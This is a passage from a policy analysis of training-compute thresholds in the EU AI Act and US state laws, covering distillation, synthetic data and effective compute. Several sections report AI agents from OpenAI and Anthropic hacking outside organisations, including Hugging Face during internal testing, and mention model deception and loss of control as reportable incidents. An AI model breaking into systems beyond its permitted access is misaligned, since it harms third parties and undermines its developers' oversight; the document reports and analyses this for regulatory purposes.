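Estimates are allowed to be off by up to 30 percent of the reported figure, so a developer that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 10²⁵ and still be within the permitted error. Developers can add up operations from the model's design, as in 6ND, or multiply the number of processors by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The allowance isn't especially generous, since Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 sets of estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Accounting errors of this size matter less than differences in data. The working estimate for filtering and mixing alone was a factor of two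 or three, which a more exact count of operations would not reduce.

### Training on another company's outputs

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on solutions generated by another company's reasoning model, much as DeepSeek did with solutions from its own R1. If the solutions are private, the company has to count the compute used to generate them, roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in DeepSeek's case, plus the compute used for any solutions it discarded. It can leave out the compute used to train the reasoning model. If it buys the solutions through an API and doesn't know the reasoning model's size, it has to estimate the compute used to generate them, and a notification to the Commission would have to describe the approximations.

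These sums may be unnecessary, because the company might not count as the model's provider, the Act's term for the developer who bears the duties. Under the Commission's indicator, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't learn or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. Training on R1's solutions took about a sixteenth of the lower figure.

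The Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. That is probably true, but smaller modifications can also do this. The students distilled from R1 are one example. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models is another, and it used about 600 times less compute than the rule requires. When a model is modified with a small amount of well-chosen data, the number of operations is a poor guide to how much the model has changed.

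The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. It also calls the fraction indicative. The underlying question is whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still argue that a small fine-tuning run had made a company a new provider. There is no numerical threshold for when that might happen.

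A small model distilled from its developer's own flagship may share the flagship's duties, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. It also mentions distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. This is less clear if the small model has its own large pretraining run, as phi-4 did, since the Commission says that a lifecycle starts with such a run.

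The Commission's reading also partly addresses Pistillo and Villalobos's worry about a powerful teacher model that its developer never releases. A model can count as on the EU market if its developer uses it in internal processes essential for providing a product or service to others. Producing training data for a commercial student model could plausibly qualify, though no court has ruled on this. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

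### Should generated text count at all?

Erben and colleagues would count an operation as training compute only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. One of their examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, more than 99 percent of the total, while training on the move took about 10¹¹. They would count the search because it used the model's latest evaluations and would have been much less useful to any other model.

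They would exclude the compute used to make a dataset that any developer could store and reuse. They see making such a dataset as closer to collecting human text than to training a model. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. They also want to treat companies that generate text themselves the same as those that acquire it elsewhere, since both gain from better data in the same way.

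They also argue on practical grounds that nobody can reliably attribute the compute used to generate training data. A developer may discard nine drafts out of ten or 99 out of 100, so there is no standard amount of compute per finished example. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, contains rated answers from 17 models, many of which are closed and have undisclosed compute. On shared processors, usage logs don't distinguish generation from training, and when a developer uses a teacher model through an API, the logs belong to another company.

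This objection is strong for text that comes from outside, but much weaker for text that a developer generates itself, because the developer knows how many parameters its model uses per token and can record how many tokens the model generates, including those it discards. Twice the product of these two numbers gives the compute without any processor logs. Erben and colleagues themselves note that counting operations from a model's design makes it possible to assign them to particular techniques. The Commission asks only for a best estimate within the 30 percent margin.

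A better reason for doubt is that the compute used to generate a text is a poor measure of its value as training data, as the contrast between rewritten web pages and R1's solutions showed. The Commission's rule still has some use, because it prevents a developer from moving much of its compute into private data generation and leaving it out of the total. But it won't make the total a much better guide to a model's ability.

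### Models on either side of the threshold

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, came out in December 2024. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the Act's 10²⁵ threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20 percent of R1's compute budget, which would bring R1's total to about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Despite its strong results in mathematics, R1 would therefore have used less than half the compute needed to trigger the presumption. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, also released in 2024, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

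Better data is only one possible reason for DeepSeek's low figure. V3 also activates only a small share of its parameters for each token, which greatly reduces compute regardless of the training data. The case shows that an efficient developer can train a very strong model and stay below the threshold, but it doesn't show how much of the efficiency came from data.

Newer models of this type are more likely to cross the threshold if their developers use more text. With V3's 37 billion active parameters, a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP at 45 trillion tokens. With 36 trillion tokens, the amount used for two of the small models in the Commission's examples, a model needs about 46 billion active parameters to reach it. A developer just below these figures could cross the threshold by repeating its data for a few more passes, even if this hardly improved the model. It could also stay below the threshold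 by filtering more strictly and training on fewer tokens, without making the model worse.

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Erben and colleagues forecast the count for three dates up to August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models. Such a wide range is of little use for planning, but they thought hundreds were possible by 2026. The forecast mentioned earlier, of 165 models by the end of 2028, is much lower than their upper estimates.

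Because of these numbers, they recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argued that a regulator can thoroughly examine only a limited number of models, and that many of those above 10²⁵ FLOP belong to an earlier generation and probably pose no systemic risk. Raising the threshold fits the wording of the Act, since the Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level and expects the standard to rise as the best models improve.

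Raising the threshold would also widen the range of compute in which good data lets a capable model avoid notification. With a 2.5-fold advantage from its data, a developer could use up to 10²⁶ FLOP without notifying the Commission and get a model equal to an ordinary one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues accept that better data and algorithms will make smaller models highly capable. They would rather have the Commission designate those models individually than lower the threshold, since a lower threshold would cover many older systems. This approach is reasonable, but it only works if officials identify the efficient models and designate them.

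One proposal is for a regulator to compare each model's benchmark scores with its declared compute and investigate any model that scores unusually well for its compute. This is mainly meant to catch developers who under-report, but it would also identify models trained on exceptionally good data whose developers reported honestly. In either case, a model that matches the most advanced models belongs in the Act's systemic-risk class, so the test results would matter more than the reason for them.

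### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The work falls to its AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A staff of that size is a reason to keep the list of models short, as Erben and colleagues wanted.

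The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler writes that the Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their extra duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn about an undeclared training run or a hidden teacher model.

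In the best-known inquiry, the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked into outside organisations, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing before release. If they are right, the Commission would have little authority over a model while its developer is first finding out what it can do, however much compute the developer has declared.

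None of these disputes is about how anyone counted FLOP. Accounts of the first months of enforcement include no change to the 10²⁵ figure and no case of the Commission designating a model below it. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

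## Compute thresholds in US federal and state rules

The US compute threshold was introduced by a presidential order and now remains mainly in state law. The usual figure is still the order's 10²⁶ FLOP, which was meant to be provisional. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were trained with less compute than that, so even people who support compute thresholds now doubt the figure.

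### The federal rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order defined these models by the dangers they could pose and told the Commerce Department to write a technical definition. Until the department did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also covered computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster at that minimum would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

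In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from any company that planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations within the next six months, so the government would have known about these models before they existed. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A separate export rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send the parameters of a model trained with more than that to most countries, unless the parameters were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

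The Treasury's rules on American investment in Chinese technology also use compute thresholds. They stayed in force after the revocation because they rest on a different executive order. Since January 2025 they have barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and required them to report some investments in companies whose systems exceed 10²³. These rules restrict investors and give the government no information about training runs in the United States.

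An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to leading models. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so people outside the process cannot tell whether it selects models by compute. No published federal rule now requires an American developer to report or test a model because of its training compute. Congress may add one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe two proposals from November, a revised FRONTIER Act and a new SAFE AI Act, but consider fast federal legislation unlikely.

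### California's SB 53

State legislators reused the 10²⁶ threshold from the 2023 order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, notes that American bills often set a high compute threshold. California's first attempt, SB 1047, used the same figure as the order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, warning that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law with the same threshold.

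SB 53 defines three terms, each building on the one before, and the California Department of Technology reproduces the definitions on its page about the law. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained or started to train such a model, and has used or intends to use that much compute itself. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

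Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, they must also confidentially send the state summaries of risks from using their own models internally. This duty is valuable in a law of this kind because a powerful teacher model may never be released.

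According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed an earlier draft of the bill in response to its opponents. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. In one of the law's findings, quoted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

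CSIS points out that SB 53 places duties only on developers, while its predecessor, SB 1047, would also have covered compute providers and auditors. Because SB 53 gives cloud companies no role, the state depends largely on developers, and on employees who come forward, to learn which models exceed the threshold.

### What California counts

The compute total under SB 53 includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by stopping pretraining at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and using another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Post-training takes a growing share of compute, so including it matters more than it did when Biden's order introduced the threshold.

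California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, which leaves room for argument, whereas the EU counts the compute used to generate text privately. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at each problem. The compute for writing them is hard to separate from "computing for" reinforcement learning, so a developer should probably count it. If a finished teacher model writes the same solutions beforehand and the developer stores them in a file, the developer can argue that this work was data preparation and leave it out, even though the student model might learn much the same thing either way.

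At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the dispute hardly matters for a small student. The 14-billion-parameter student in the earlier accounting example used 0.8 percent of California's threshold for its own training. Adding the compute for all the writing brings the total to 1.6 percent, and adding the teacher's entire training brings it to 21 percent. That last total is 208 percent of the EU's threshold, so a state that lowered its threshold to the EU's level would have to decide which compute to count.

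California's definition of a developer creates a different gap. Suppose one company publishes the parameters of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and another trains it with a further 10²⁴ FLOP to add a new skill. The modified model seems to count as a frontier model, since the total includes the original run. But the second company has not itself used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it isn't a frontier developer, even if its well-chosen data changed the model greatly.

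### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test.

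The distillation clause was weaker than it looked. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, its $5 million threshold buys around 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eight times what the 14-billion-parameter student model needed. At the same rate, training the 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek-R1's solutions would cost around $1,400. The clause would also have excluded R1's students because R1 almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a clause has little effect on the cheapest kind of distillation, in which an existing model is trained on a modest set of worked solutions.

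A distillation clause could still work against the "incognito" teacher that Pistillo and Villalobos describe if the student had a large training run of its own. The clause would cover a student model because of the model it learned from, which a simple operation count can't do. To also cover students that are cheap to train, the legislature would have to remove the cost floor, and the law would then apply to hobbyists. A revenue test would exempt most hobbyists, but it would also exempt any small company that built a dangerous model.

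Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The details vary by state. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS, while California sets deadlines that depend on the incident's severity.

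The rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Size or cost test | Synthetic data and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | None | Not mentioned |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later training | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Not mentioned |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ | Compute cost above $100 million | Covers students that cost over $5 million, if the teacher is a frontier model |
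| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, including later training | None | Counts private synthetic data, but not the teacher's training |

### An incident outside the reporting duty

In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing, and California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

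SB 53's reporting threshold depends on the type of incident. A loss of control over a frontier model is reportable in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also qualify, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposes another company's data can fall outside both categories, regardless of the model's training compute.

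The remedies proposed afterwards likewise do not address the 10²⁶ compute threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The company wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. In September, Governor Newsom asked officials in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to consider a wider definition of a reportable incident, independent verification inside the labs and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

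State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. He may be right about the safety duties, but signing it would not have helped with efficient models, since both bills used the same compute threshold.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including models "that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", according to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The discussion also reports a clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic said many of the models used "considerably less".

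McCandlish did not name the models or give a total for any of them. Since the claim covers only "most" of them, the strongest could have used more than 10²⁶, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, guesses that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable did. The clarification, as relayed there, doesn't mention synthetic data generation, so the totals may not follow the EU's counting method.

The disclosure also does not measure the value of better data. McCandlish credits better algorithms without singling out data. At a company like Anthropic, the compute multiplier combines the effects of architecture, training methods, data selection and perhaps distillation from larger Claude models, which nobody outside the company can separate.

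Even so, this disclosure is stronger evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold than most of what critics had before, because it comes from a developer describing its own products. Outside estimates can be unreliable even when they are careful. Nesov had estimated that pretraining the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and after the disclosure he revised his assumptions about their size, training data and arithmetic precision. A regulator that relies on public information could also place a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

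Under SB 53, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer and needs a safety framework if even one of its models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. But the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply to frontier models, and a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP isn't one. Anthropic could publish this information voluntarily, though a competitor in the same position might not. In the EU, the same model would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

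*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, says the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. It lists the choice of companies to cover among California's early decisions. If some of the most capable models fall below the threshold, the state loses evidence about models it set out to study.

The commenter backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because a hidden project might need less hardware than negotiators assumed. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and this year's methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Both of his inputs are guesses, but the reply is sound as far as it goes. Compute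 can still constrain the building of today's efficient models even if a threshold is set too high to cover them.

### California's review and the December bill

Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish also cites a California review, probably the one Governor Newsom commissioned in September and the state published on 18 November. The governor's office summarises it in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The review recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

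The recommendations in the governor's summary include no compute figure and describe baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, those standards would cover an efficient developer however few operations it used, and compute would at most decide which companies face additional duties. Legislators would still have to decide which companies "all" covers, because independent testing at every stage is expensive and most AI companies train nothing close to the frontier. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

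California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced on 7 December, uses compute differently. State Senator Josh Becker's bill, whose sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta, would limit the share of computing power that leading developers devote to AI systems that improve themselves. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that developers would publish monthly figures on how they divide compute between safety work and advancing capabilities, which independent evaluators would verify. The state's emergency services office would review the limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a wider package that also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

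A company can escape a fixed threshold by training a smaller model more efficiently, but it can't escape a cap on a share of compute that way. Differences in efficiency still weaken the cap, however. If two labs have equal computing power and face the same cap, but one gets three times as much improvement from each operation, that lab can make three times as much progress.

The bill would also make developers wait before using a new model internally to train others. Depending on the wording, that could delay distillation from a new flagship model. None of the thresholds based on operation counts does this. Lawmakers would need to decide whether having a model write training data for its successor counts as self-improvement. Counting it would bring ordinary synthetic data production at the largest labs under the cap, but excluding it would let a lab move much of the relevant work into data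 generation.

### What a tenfold cut would fix

Lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers would cover Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and many of the models that McCandlish described, though perhaps not all, since he gave no lower limit. The cut is generous as a correction for data quality, since it allows for a compute multiplier of up to 10 and the working estimate for filtering and mixing was 2 or 3. If data contributed a factor of 2.5, a developer could gain another factor of 4 from architecture and training methods before its model dropped below the new threshold.

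A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still exclude some developers and models. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company. If the inefficient model used 10²⁶ FLOP, the efficient one would use 2.4 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4.1 × 10²⁴, would also fall below the threshold.

The added burden looks manageable. With the revenue test, most of the newly covered models would come from firms that already run safety programmes. Without it, the threshold would reach many small companies, because training at 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Even then, by the 2025 forecast mentioned earlier, the tenfold cut would only about double the number of models covered at the end of 2028. That forecast may need revising if other developers have become as economical as Anthropic.

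Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can pay for compliance, but it doesn't reliably show who can build a dangerous model, so the revenue test produces its own false negatives. A lab funded by investors may have thousands of processors and almost no sales. Under Anthropic's proposal, it would not count as a large developer, so the lower threshold wouldn't apply to it.

The disclosure also weakens the case for raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, as Erben and colleagues advised. At that level, the Commission would have to find and designate many of the Claude models individually, or go without their notifications.

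Lowering the compute threshold would not help in cases where a small amount of data makes the difference, such as training a student model on R1's solutions or restoring filtered biological knowledge. Any threshold low enough to cover either case would also cover ordinary developers. A lower threshold would not have made the Hugging Face incident reportable either.

The threshold would also need to fall again if the aim is to catch a fixed level of ability. At Ho's central estimate of tenfold progress a year, a tenfold cut makes up for one year of drift. At the ends of his range, it makes up for about seven months or a little over three years. California's procedure for updating its definitions is weak because only the legislature can adopt changes. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and its aims include making the definitions easy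 and verifiable. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The public comment period for the department's first review ended on 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's disclosure.

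## Effective compute and pretraining loss as corrected measures

A legislature could correct the compute count instead of repeatedly lowering its threshold. If a developer's data and methods get three times as much out of each operation as the reference recipe does, the law could treat 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used by that developer as 1.5 × 10²⁵. AI companies call this corrected total effective compute. Another option is to ignore operations and measure pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting held-out text, which reflects both the amount of compute and the quality of the data. Loss became a serious policy proposal in November 2026, when OpenAI published figures for its models and suggested that developers agree on limits. Anthropic replied with its own figures and three objections.

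### From loss to effective compute

Effective compute is raw compute C multiplied by m, the efficiency of the developer's recipe relative to a fixed reference recipe:

effective compute = m × C

This multiplier works like the one for datasets, but it covers architecture and training method as well as data. To find it, a tester trains several small models with the reference recipe, each with a different amount of compute, and fits a curve to their losses. The tester then measures the new model's loss on the same text and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the reference recipe would need to match it. The multiplier, m, is that estimate divided by the compute used to train the new model.

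Suppose the reference models have losses of 2.60, 2.34 and 2.15 at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. This curve fits them:

L = 1.70 + 0.90 × (C/10²⁰)^−0.15

A developer with a new recipe trains a model with 10²² FLOP and gets a loss of 2.08. Setting L to 2.08 and solving for C gives 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, so the multiplier m is 3.1. The developer then uses the recipe for a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is half the EU threshold. If the multiplier holds, the effective compute is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold.

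Small errors in loss become large errors in the compute estimate, because converting loss back to compute raises a ratio to the power of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. If the new model's loss had been 2.07, the multiplier would have been 3.7, and at 2.09 it would have been 2.6. Errors matter even more for large models because the loss curve flattens as compute grows. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the reference recipe would reach a loss of 1.86. Reading that loss 0.01 too low would raise the compute estimate by about half, and reading it 0.01 too high would cut the estimate by a third.

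### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic built effective compute into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments from 2023. The original version called for tests of dangerous abilities at least once for every fourfold increase in effective compute during training. The October 2024 revision kept the factor of four as a sign that a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. It also called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, which effective compute could miss. In February 2026 Anthropic reorganised the policy around risk reports due every three to six months, which largely replaced the fourfold rule.

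A company can apply such a rule far more easily than a government can. Anthropic was comparing its own models with each other, and it could choose the reference recipe and test text without anyone outside having to agree. A factor of four is also large enough to leave room for error. On the example curve, going from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.03, but a careful tester could still detect the difference.

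### How fast efficiency has risen, and how much is data

The best-known early estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts for *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Their method can't show how much of this gain came from data because it accounts for the size of each training set but not its quality, so cleaner text and better network designs both show up as progress over time.

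Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the sources of the gains. The earlier estimate implied that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But when the team removed individual innovations from small models, the ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other papers that further innovations added less than another tenfold. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Including this effect, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain at the largest scales, while progress for small models was much slower.

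Dividing 22,000 by 6,930 leaves a factor of about 3.2 unexplained. Better data could plausibly explain this gap, but so could error in either estimate. The experiments compared network designs and training methods, not datasets.

Estimates from 2026 are higher. Ho's central figure had risen to tenfold a year, and he suspects that better data accounts for most of it, though this is unconfirmed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a stronger claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability over the past few years, so total training compute is a much worse guide to ability than loss is. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute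 explained 80 to 90 percent of performance among the top models. However, their data ended in March 2025, and Kaplan could draw on another year and a half of models. His claim also doesn't separate data from other improvements.

The only estimates that isolate the effect of data come from controlled experiments on small models, and these compare datasets at a single point in time instead of tracking progress over years. Nobody can say with much confidence whether data accounts for a fifth of recent efficiency gains or most of them. This uncertainty doesn't matter for effective compute, because the multiplier covers all the gains together. It matters more for predicting whether competitors will catch up, since a company can keep its data secret more easily than a training technique that its former employees remember.

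### Why effective compute is hard to write into law

Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute is a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but reject it as a first filter because it is much harder to measure. The three reference runs in the example would cost under $10,000 in computing at the price they give, so cost isn't what makes effective compute hard to measure.

A law would first have to name a reference recipe, and the choice can decide which models the law covers. Apple's BETR filter had a multiplier of 4.7 over lightly cleaned web text, but 1.8 or 2.5 over DCLM-Baseline. If those figures held for a larger run, a developer that trained on BETR data with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute relative to the web text, and between 7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ relative to DCLM-Baseline. Legislators could choose either reference, provided they set the threshold to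 match and then kept the reference fixed. A public dataset with a published training program would be the natural choice because outsiders could repeat the runs.

They would also have to choose the test text. A recipe heavy in code might have a multiplier of 5 on code and 1.5 on prose. Averaging the two means deciding how much each ability matters, and engineers can't settle that for a legislature.

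The multiplier also changes with the size of the run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers. In the worked example, the tester measured m at 10²² FLOP and applied it to a run 500 times as large. This is valid only if the new recipe improves with compute at the same rate as the reference. If its exponent were 0.14 instead of 0.15, m would shrink from 3.1 to 2.1 at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the effective compute would be almost exactly 10²⁵. With an exponent of 0.16, m would grow to 4.7 and the effective compute to 2.4 × 10²⁵. A few small runs can't distinguish these exponents reliably. Measuring the finished model's loss avoids extrapolating the new recipe, but the tester still has to extrapolate the reference curve over the same range.

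An accurate multiplier is also a trade secret, since competitors could use it to judge how far ahead a company's methods are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how companies might respond. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. A regulator could similarly inspect the measurements in private and publish only whether the model exceeds the threshold.

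Without inspection, the law would depend on each developer's own figures, which the developer could lower in many ways, such as tuning its small models badly, picking a test text far from its training data, or reporting the multiplier of last year's recipe. With raw compute, the developer has fewer choices, and a cloud company could at least check the hours of processor use.

An effective compute multiplier based on pretraining loss also has the limits of that measure. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

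### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

A law could instead assume a rate of progress and lower its threshold automatically. If T₀ is the initial threshold and g is the assumed yearly gain in efficiency, then after t years the threshold is

T = T₀/gᵗ

With a scheduled threshold, developers would know each year's figure in advance, and nobody would have to reveal a training recipe. The schedule would handle steady, industry-wide progress reasonably well if legislators knew g, the yearly gain. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, a 2.8-fold yearly gain puts the threshold at 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three years, while a tenfold gain puts it at 10²³. At 50-fold, the top of Ho's range, it would be 8 × 10²⁰, which five A100 processors could exceed in a week. Legislators could reasonably adopt a slow schedule, but a schedule at the fast end would soon cover university coursework.

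A schedule corrects for the average change over time, but not for differences between models trained at the same time. Progress is also uneven, so a rate fitted to years with few improvements will be too slow when several improvements come close together.

Even so, a law meant to cover a fixed level of ability will probably have to lower its threshold over time. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued for its proposed tenfold cut since June 2026. Kaplan expects that rising research productivity could let a company stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. He adds that total computing power would still matter because the company would need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A legislature could start with a slow automatic cut and let a regulator speed it up based on evidence. That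 evidence could include an inexpensive yearly measurement of how much less compute the best public training recipe needs than the previous year's.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

If testers have to measure loss to calculate effective compute, a law could set its threshold directly in loss. Two developers whose recipes differ 40-fold in efficiency would then face the same requirement when their base models predict text equally well. This would correct for both drift and spread, but only in pretraining.

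In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using loss as a common measure across companies. He regards most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that a model gains by learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

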